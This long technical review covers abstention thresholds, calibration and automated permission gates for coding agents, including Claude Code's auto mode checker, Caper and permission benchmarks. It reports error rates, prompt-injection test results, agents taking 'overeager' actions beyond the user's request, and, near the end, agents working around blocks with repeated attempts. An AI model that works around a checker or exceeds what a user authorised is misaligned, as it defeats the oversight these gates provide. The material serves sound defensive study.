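An agent has an implicit threshold even if nobody gives it one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models that predicted hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. Each case came with a hint, such as that 91% of applicants with a similar credit score had their loans approved. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The researchers fitted a line to the escalation rate at each level of accuracy and defined the threshold as the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

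The table gives these thresholds along with the error cost that would justify each one under the cost rule.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 reviews |
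| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would usually escalate even if its prediction were certain to be right. The prompt mentioned no costs, so none of these thresholds is a mistake in itself. But a shop that replaced one model with another could change its costs considerably without noticing. If each model always escalated below its threshold and never above it, GPT-5-mini would cost the shop $2,750 per 1,000 refunds, GPT-5-nano $2,000 and Llama 3.3 70B $5,000. Larger models did not consistently have higher or lower thresholds than smaller ones from the same developer.

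To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints and measured how often the model still acted. If it acted as often as it had with a hint of 90%, they took 90% as its estimate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

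The researchers then told two models that a wrong decision is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its confidence is below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the choice that this threshold requires.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
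| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B until it could also reason before deciding. Reasoning alone didn't help it either, because it escalated less often.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint and applying the cost rule to it. The trained model made the right choice in all but one borderline case, even for film preferences, which were not in its training data.

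This result depended on the hints. Without them, the model invented accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned to do the calculation but not to judge its own accuracy. A developer who has a reliable probability for each case can do the same calculation in one line of code.

### Abstaining without following the number

A prompt's wording can raise a model's abstention rate even if the model isn't following the threshold. Moon separated the two effects in 12 small open models, three training stages from each of four families. The prompts used the version of the rule that gives t points for abstaining. Some also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

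| Average abstention rate | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, the opposite of what the rule requires. On 13.5% of questions on average, and 40% for one model, the model declined to answer at a lower threshold but answered at a higher one, so its decisions could not all be right under any fixed belief about the answer.

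With the extra line in the prompt, abstention was already at 93% and could hardly rise, but that objection doesn't apply to the prompts without the line, where it had plenty of room. Even with the line, a model would be right to decline at all three thresholds if it thought it had less than a 50% chance on nearly every question, but that belief would be too pessimistic. After recalibration, P(True) put 46% of the answers above 0.5, and 71% of those were right.

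Moon then removed the need for models to estimate how likely they were to be right. On 50 questions, the prompt showed the model its own answer, gave the probability that it was right, and repeated the scoring rule. For example, an answer with a stated 80% probability of being right is worth giving at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037, compared with 0.182 in an abstract version with no question or answer. Seeing an actual answer seems to make the rule harder to apply, perhaps because some models gave their own opinion of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability.

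### Model size, wording and task

Larger models respond to a stated threshold more often, but size does not fully explain which models respond. GPT-4o and the frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as t rose. However, two models with 32 billion parameters in Moon's study changed their abstention rate by only about one percentage point between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 when the prompt included the extra line. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found in *Honesty over Accuracy* that 11 frontier models hardly responded to penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a 100-point penalty and a 10% error rate, the average score is about −9, while abstaining every time would score 0.

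These results may reflect the task as much as the models. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, which a model may not recognise. A model that has worked out a solution to a mathematics problem may be almost certain of it even when it is wrong. A penalty of 100 corresponds to a threshold of 0.99, so a model that is 99.5% sure of every answer would be following the rule by answering every question. The experiment can't distinguish a model that ignores the penalty from one that is badly overconfident.

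The wording of the prompt also greatly affects how often a model abstains. The prompt that Kumaran and colleagues used for GPT-4o produced almost no abstention in Gemma 3 27B until the threshold reached 80%. They had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%, so the Gemma results come from a prompt chosen because it made the model abstain. In Moon's test at t = 0.75, different ways of stating the same rule led to average abstention rates between 10% and 35%. A sentence that allowed the model to say "I don't know" but gave no threshold led to 55%.

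How the decision is set up probably matters too. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave models an accuracy figure, let them reason before deciding, and asked for the decision in a separate step. GPT-5-mini then chose correctly 87% of the time. Moon's models also received a probability, but had to reply immediately with one letter. Models that can use a given probability may still barely respond to a threshold when they have to judge their own answers. Two somewhat larger models in Moon's study, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded clearly to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability, but changed their abstention by only about 3 points when it didn't.

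No study has varied size, wording and task on the same questions, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the difference. The models tested are also older than the current frontier, and newer ones may follow thresholds better. A developer can test whether a model follows a threshold by running the same few hundred cases at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A model that does will decline more cases as the threshold rises and will rarely accept one that it declined at a lower threshold.

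### Training models to abstain

Training might make models follow a threshold when prompts don't. Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" when p, the probability of being right, exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so a λ of 10 corresponds to a threshold of 0.91. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems for each of several values of λ. The scores below are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

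| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each model did best at the penalty it had trained for. The pattern was clearer on logic puzzles, where a smaller model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones. Its error rate was below 2%, compared with about 15% without a penalty. Too high a penalty made training collapse, and with a penalty of 20 the model abstained on every puzzle.

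A threshold that changes from case to case would require either many such models or one model that reads the penalty from the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried the second option by varying the penalty between 0 and 10 during training. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the penalty increased, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the varying penalties, did slightly better than the model trained with varying penalties.

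Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, had even less success with this approach. They put a random threshold t between 0 and 1 in each training prompt, using the rule from the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. Qwen3-4B learned to abstain more overall, but the threshold did not affect when it abstained, and it declined questions even at t = 0.

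They then trained the model to give a confidence p with each answer and left the threshold to a separate program. The reward is the answer's average score over all thresholds t between 0 and 1, where the program answers whenever p is at least t. This is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is therefore 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. A model that is right 75% of the time gets an average reward of 0.56 by stating 0.75, but only 0.50 by stating either 0.50 or 1.

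On difficult competition mathematics, Wu and colleagues' model gained more than GPT-5 from filtering answers by stated confidence. They compared the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, with the ratio when the model answers everything. On a logarithmic scale, the gain was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5. The gain reflects how well a model separates its right answers from its wrong ones, not how many problems it solves. On SimpleQA, which is unlike the training problems, the model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This result is less impressive because a model that knows few of the answers can keep its calibration error low by always stating low confidence.

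Moon tried ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. A version of OLMo 3 7B trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5, but only 17% at 0.3, a lower threshold not used in its training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, including at new thresholds. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions this version answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 5% to 93%.

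### Learned selectors and external thresholds

A threshold applied outside the model can't fail in this way. Whichever score is used, a higher threshold accepts the same cases or fewer, and the wording of the prompt can affect the score but not how it is compared with the threshold. Moon applied such a threshold to recalibrated P(True) on the questions used to test the abstention line. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

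| Threshold | Answered with the abstention line | Right among those | Answered with the external threshold | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

Only the external threshold made the models more selective as the stakes rose. At 0.5, the models scored clearly higher with it than with the prompt and answered many more questions, but the difference in score was small or uncertain at the higher thresholds. The external threshold also had an advantage over the prompt because Moon recalibrated the confidence score on labelled questions of the same kind.

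In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) give the most direct comparison of training and external thresholds. They trained Qwen3-14B in four ways with reinforcement learning. Separately, they trained a copy of the model as a selector, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions, to estimate whether a proposed answer to a question is right. They calibrated the selector's scores on another 500 questions and accepted an answer only if its score exceeded the threshold.

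The test used thresholds (t) of 0.65 and 0.85. A right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0. The results are averages over both thresholds, except for the error rates, which are calculated from all answers pooled together.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Answered | Wrong among those | NQ-Open: score | Answered | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
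| Best reinforcement learning | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Calibrated P(True) | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than calibrated P(True) and made fewer errors. Most of the extra answers came at the threshold of 0.85, where calibrated P(True) accepted two of 2,000 answers and the selector accepted 21%. Using the 8,000 labels only to rescale P(True) didn't improve the result. The selector did better because it ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, raising the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85.

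Results from the four versions of reinforcement learning varied too much between training runs to show which changes helped. In the best version, raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in a control whose reward didn't depend on the threshold.

Terven and colleagues identify one possible reason. Their training method compares the reward for each response with the average reward for other responses to the same question. If the model abstains in none of the sampled responses, raising the threshold by 0.20 lowers every reward by 0.20 and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The model can learn directly from the threshold only when it abstains in some of the responses. The training was also short, and longer runs or more varied samples might work better.

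Training a model for a fixed error penalty can work better than applying an external threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their separately trained models with a model that stated its confidence and abstained below a threshold. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the separately trained models scored higher when there was a penalty, especially a high one. Training for a fixed penalty may therefore suit a system whose stakes never change. The refund agent, however, has a threshold of 0.90 for ordinary cases and 0.9875 for costly ones, so this approach would require training and maintaining two models, and retraining them whenever the cost of a review changed.

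The external threshold's main weakness is that it works poorly on new data. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, every method in the table scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. At a threshold of 0.65, no more than 35% of accepted answers should be wrong, but 46% of the answers the selector accepted were wrong. Strict automatic grading explains part of the shortfall. A person who reviewed 75 of the NQ-Open responses found 19 correct ones that the grader had marked wrong, and correcting those grades raised the selector's score from −0.012 to −0.004.

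When Moon moved the external filter from TriviaQA to the more obscure questions of PopQA, the filter scored below both the abstention line and a policy of always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75. The opposite move did less harm. After recalibration on PopQA, the filter was too cautious on TriviaQA but still beat the abstention line at 0.5. A developer who has to calibrate a filter on one kind of case and use it on another should therefore calibrate on the harder kind.

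Labelling some of the new cases is better still. The selector ranked answers well even on NQ-Open, with an AUROC of 0.79, so recalibrating it on a sample of those questions might have made it useful. The sample may not need to be large. When Moon used 100 labelled questions to calibrate an external threshold of 0.75 for one model, the result was worse than abstaining every time. With 200 questions it was better than abstaining, and increasing the number to 2,540 added little.

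## Automated and human approval of coding agents' actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve most actions, because a wrong command can delete work or expose passwords. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing this default with auto mode, in which a separate model, the checker, reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode. Like the external thresholds for question answering, the checker works outside the agent, but it answers yes or no instead of giving a score. It has to judge both what is dangerous and what the user permitted.

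### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a design in which an action goes through up to four steps, though most never reach the third.

1. Rules settle some actions in advance. A user can always allow, always forbid or always ask about a certain kind of command. Auto mode ignores allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
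2. The gate allows actions that only read information, and edits to most files in the project folder. Users can undo such edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
3. The checker makes a fast decision on everything else, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the agent carries it out.
4. If it does flag the action, the checker looks at the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding. Only this slower check can block.

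When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't argue for its own proposal, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the checker directly. When Anthropic gave the checker the withheld material, it became worse at catching dangerous actions. A version that received only the proposed actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

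### What changes with context

Auto mode has no numerical threshold that users can adjust. Its strictness depends on the wording of its instructions and on the situation, so the same command may pass in one session and not in another. Anthropic's documentation gives several examples.

| Context | Effect on the gate |
|---|---|
| The user has ruled something out, such as deploying before a review | The checker blocks it, even if the usual rules allow it, until the user lifts the ban |
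| The user has approved a specific dangerous action | The checker can allow that action once, but a general remark is not enough |
| An administrator has listed trusted servers | The agent may send data to them |
| The agent created a job earlier in the session | The agent may delete that job, but not other people's |
| A command might discard unsaved changes | The checker first learns whether there are any |

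Most of these rules work like a threshold that rises with the harm an error could do. Deleting a job the agent started does little harm, while deleting a colleague's may destroy days of work. The checker should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, whatever the user writes. This is like requiring a review of every irreversible action regardless of its score.

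Users can't change the gate's limits of 3 and 20 blocks, and the documentation describes no adjustment for the agent's record in earlier sessions or for how many prompts the user has already answered. A ban stated in the conversation is less reliable than a written rule, because the checker rereads the conversation each time and can no longer see the ban if Claude Code removes it when shortening a long conversation to save space.

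### Error rates of the two checks

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the checks on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions allowed | Artificial data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
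| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check reviews only the actions that the fast check has flagged, so it can release those actions but cannot block anything the fast check let through. It released about 95% of the flagged ordinary actions and about 11% of the flagged overeager ones.

Whether the slower check is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 100,000 actions the slower check prevents about 8,100 false blocks but lets through about 10 more dangerous actions. It is worth using if one dangerous action does less harm than about 780 false blocks. If one action in 100 is dangerous, that threshold falls to about 77 false blocks.

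Even a false rejection rate of 0.4% matters in a long session, which may involve hundreds of checks. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 200 checks is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or 55%. A gate that ended the session at the first block would needlessly stop more than half of these sessions. In auto mode, a false block usually leads to just one retry, because the agent reads the reason and finds another way. With the fast check alone, a 200-check session would contain 17 false blocks on average.

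False blocks are probably not independent. If the checker has no record that a server belongs to the user's company, it may block every command that involves the server. If errors were independent, three particular checks in a row would all be false blocks only about once in 16 million times, so three blocks in a row strongly suggest that the checker is missing information or that the agent is attempting something it shouldn't.

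The 17% is less certain than the 0.4%. It is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that escaped notice. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had written as permission for the action. A request to tidy up, for example, does not authorise an irreversible deletion. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

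Anthropic has since replaced the model behind the checker and given it more information. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The checker missed 12% of these attacks before the changes and 7% after. The article gives no new false rejection rate, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from distinguishing attacks from safe actions more accurately and how much came from rejecting more actions overall.

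The article also reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average in the same kind of test without auto mode, so the gate had almost nothing to stop. The effect of a gate is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when it had full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

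### How well people check

Asking the user for approval works only if the user reads the request. After approving dozens of harmless commands, people tend to stop paying attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Users approved 93% of permission requests according to the March article and 97% according to the August one. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

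The better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals imply the following overlap.

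| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the checker missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors were independent of the checker's. Requiring a person's approval as well would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have meant a prompt for every action. Adjusting the threshold for reviewers' mistakes, as the cost rule allows, matters much more with reviewers like these than with ones who are wrong 4% of the time.

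The testers also became less careful, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The checker's rate stayed the same. This supports sending people fewer requests, though even the early rate is low. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of each dangerous command was random. If it wasn't, part of the decline could reflect differences between testers with long sessions and those with short ones.

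The experiment has other limits. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes could not damage their own projects, and developers might be more careful with their own work. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful or more inclined to keep going. Each person faced only one planted command. Anthropic published no figures on how often testers or the checker wrongly stopped harmless requests in these sessions, which matters because a checker that blocked nearly everything would also have caught 89% of the dangerous commands.

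The commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas overeager actions in real work often look like sensible problem-solving. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that the agent can work with fewer interruptions. These objections cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the finding that the checker caught more dangerous commands than the testers. To match the checker, careful developers would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did.

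Weaker evidence from real use also favors auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions. Differences in the kinds of work or the reasons for flagging could explain some of the gap.

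A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, and auto mode is probably a clear improvement for these users. For important changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. That advice is compatible with the experiment only if such reviews are rare enough for people to read each one. Users seem to engage more with larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

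### When the request is ambiguous

The first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much higher error rates than Anthropic had. The study gave the agent 128 tasks in managing software and servers. The user's aim was clear in each, but the request left open which things the agent should change, how much damage it might do or how risky it was. The study compared the gate's decision with the correct one for each of 253 actions that changed something.

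The gate allowed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because a rule lets the agent edit project files without a check. That rule covered 37% of all changes. Anthropic justifies it by saying that users can review and undo such edits, but some project files control things outside the project, and undoing those edits may not undo their effects. Exempting actions by kind can therefore let high-stakes ones go unchecked.

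The checker did badly even on the 160 actions it reviewed. It blocked 30% of the actions it should have blocked and 32% of those it should have allowed, which is no better than chance.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks and don't regard the two results as contradictory. They chose requests that were hard to interpret and ran the test in April 2026, before the later improvements. Still, a checker can't recover a decision the user never stated, however much it reasons. The natural fallback is to ask the user, but auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

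### Judging a command by its effects

A checker can also fail because the command's text doesn't reveal what the command will do. The same command to clean up a project may delete only temporary files in one folder and the source code in another, depending on a script that it calls. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, present a gate called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it:

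1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, an isolated container with no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files the command reads or changes and which connections it attempts.
3. It condenses the record into a short report, typically under a kilobyte, and holds back the command's output.
4. A separate model compares the effects with the user's request.
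5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the new state and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

The researchers tested Caper on 682 general tasks and on 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked the agent to run also damaged a file. Each of the 102 also had a harmless version, with the same request, files and command but a tool that did no damage, so blocking that version was always a false rejection.

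| Gate | General tasks ending in harm | Hidden-damage tasks ending in harm | Hidden-damage tasks completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper in a simpler agent program | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison, because both used the same agent, reviewing model and surrounding software. They show the value of observing effects, not the performance of Anthropic's product, since the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, an open Chinese model, and the reviewing model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. The advantage of observing effects is far too large to be due to chance on hidden damage. It is smaller on the general tasks, where the 95% ranges for the two rates slightly overlap.

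Caper also raised the share of hidden-damage tasks that the agent completed safely, because a block with a reason often led to a better plan. In one task, a database update would also have deleted three tables. After the block, the agent made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user wanted.

Because a dangerous task and its twin look identical until the command runs, the twins reveal a weakness that Anthropic's own test could not show. The dangerous and ordinary actions in Anthropic's test came from different sources, so a checker could separate many of them by how risky they looked.

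| Test | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's overeager and ordinary actions | 83% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, hidden damage and twins | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Caper, hidden damage and twins | 84.3% | 1.0% |

In everyday work, most dangerous commands probably look riskier than most harmless ones, so neither of the auto mode results fully reflects normal use. A developer who tests an approval gate only on dangerous and harmless commands that are easy to tell apart will overestimate how well it separates them in harder cases.

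Wu and colleagues then varied what the reviewing model received, using the hidden-damage tasks and their twins.

| Information for the reviewing model | Tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
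| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Adding the conversation made the reviewer more cautious, which reduced harm but blocked more twins. Asking a model to predict the command's effects didn't reduce the number of blocked twins either, partly because the model could not read compiled programs. Only observing the effects substantially reduced both harm and blocked twins. The reviewer needed only the command and its effects in this test because the hidden damage never touched a file the user had mentioned. In ordinary work, one user may want a deletion that would be disastrous for another, so the reviewer also needs to see the request.

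It also matters whether the check comes before or after the action, because some actions, such as sending a password, can't be undone. Another system, YoloFS, showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and let it undo them. Harm still occurred in 35% of the hidden-damage tasks, and in 33 of the 36 where the agent undid nothing. Slightly more of the general tasks ended in harm than with no gate, though the difference could be due to chance.

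Caper typically takes only about three seconds to decide. It raised the average cost per general task from $0.006 without a gate to a still modest $0.019, mostly to pay for the reviewing model. A bigger limitation is that Caper can undo only changes inside its container. It also observes a single run, so it can miss effects that appear later, and the tests included no attacker who had adapted to it. The shop's refund agent could use this method to test a change to its database, but not a real payment. For payments, the shop's one-day hold on $400 refunds serves a similar purpose.

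### The same action with and without permission

A checker that knows every effect of an action must still decide whether the user is allowed to order it. A $400 refund is legitimate if a manager has authorised the employee who requests it, but forbidden once the manager has withdrawn that authority. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test from such contrasts in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. Each of its 50 scenarios places the same action in two situations that permit it and two that forbid it, so a checker that always allows or always blocks is right half the time.

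The researchers tested eight checkers, not including auto mode, on 80 permitted and 80 forbidden actions. Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard made no errors. Qwen3Guard, which checks whether text is harmful, allowed every permitted action but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A content filter wouldn't block a refund request, for example, because the request contains nothing offensive or dangerous.

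A harder set contained 1,215 requests, with their correct answers, from published examples of access-control software. On this set, the researchers also combined checkers, allowing a request only if every checker approved it.

| Checker | Forbidden requests allowed (of 448) | Permitted requests allowed (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 12 | 588 |
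| Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Adding gpt-oss-safeguard to the best checker removed its one false acceptance but caused 171 more false rejections. Adding the weaker Qwen model prevented no errors and caused 109 more false rejections. Auto mode combines its two checks in the opposite way, letting an action go ahead if either check clears it. A second check of that kind reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. Developers therefore have to decide which error they want to reduce before adding a second checker.

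A gate can also look safe because its checker is broken. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed written review, it often produced output that the software could not read, and the gate blocked any action whose review was unreadable. In one run, the gate let through none of the 80 forbidden actions, but 58 of those blocks came from unreadable output and 22 from correct decisions. It also let through 10 of the 80 permitted actions. The gate let through 71 permitted actions and still no forbidden ones when the output was forced into a fixed format.

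The repair worked less well in some later runs. In one, the version with the fixed format allowed 6 forbidden actions, while the version without it allowed 1. Auto mode also blocks actions when its checker gives no usable answer. This is the safer default, but developers should count these blocks separately from refusals because they don't reflect the checker's judgement.

### Agents that work around a block

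When a blocked action is returned to the agent, a false rejection does little harm, but the agent also gets another chance to do something it shouldn't. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) found that Claude sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact. These cases show that a developer can't assume an agent will treat a refusal as final, although they were not a test of auto mode.

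Both auto mode and Caper instruct the agent to look for a safer alternative rather than another route to the same result. If the agent keeps trying anyway, a dangerous action is more likely to get through. Suppose each attempt has an independent 17% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 43% after three attempts (1 − 0.83³) and 98% after 20. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a checker that recognises an action once will often recognise it again, but the calculation shows why a gate needs to limit the number of blocked attempts as well as judge each action.

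When auto mode reaches its limit in an interactive session, the user has to decide. These requests are rare and follow several visible blocks, so people may examine them more carefully than frequent routine prompts, but the experiment with testers didn't cover such requests. In an unattended session, there may be nobody to ask. The March version of Claude Code ended such a session at the limit. According to the current Anthropic documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. A developer who leaves agents unattended on systems where mistakes could do serious damage can restore a firm limit by ending the session or pausing it until someone has reviewed the blocked actions.

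## Testing a gate before and after release

Auto mode blocked 83% of dangerous actions in one test and 4% in another, so a single test result says little about how a gate will do on other cases. It is safer to run several tests in order:

1. Calibrate the confidence score on one set of labelled cases.
2. Choose the threshold, or the rule that changes it, on a second set.
3. Measure coverage and errors on a third set. Compare the gate with a simple fixed threshold, and look at each group of cases and each level of stakes separately.
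4. Run the gate on live cases, recording its decisions without applying them.
5. Let the gate act, with a limit set in advance at which it must stop.

### Separate data for each step

A developer can't reliably test a gate on the same cases used to fit it. When scores are fitted to a sample with isotonic regression, their calibration error on that sample is always zero, even if they fit new cases badly. Similarly, when Jung and colleagues picked the lowest threshold that met their goal on one sample, it met the goal on new cases in fewer than half of the runs.

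Even a random split can make a test too easy. If three of a customer's four similar claims are in the calibration set, the fourth is hardly a new case. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) avoided this when they tested Google's AI for reading mammograms in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They set the thresholds on images from a different period than the test images, and no woman appeared in both sets.

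The third set is good for only one test. If the shop adjusts the threshold after a poor result, it has used that set to choose a threshold and needs new cases for the final test.

### Comparing gates at equal coverage

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. For the refund agent, selective risk falls from 7.5% at full coverage to 1.0% at 50% coverage. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports a similar analysis of 122,969 past breast screening examinations from Norway. An AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for suspicion of cancer. The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the AI had cleared the low-scoring examinations by itself and two radiologists had read the rest. Radiologists recall a woman for more tests when an image looks suspicious.

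| Scores cleared by AI alone | Fewer readings | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.2% | 6.1 |
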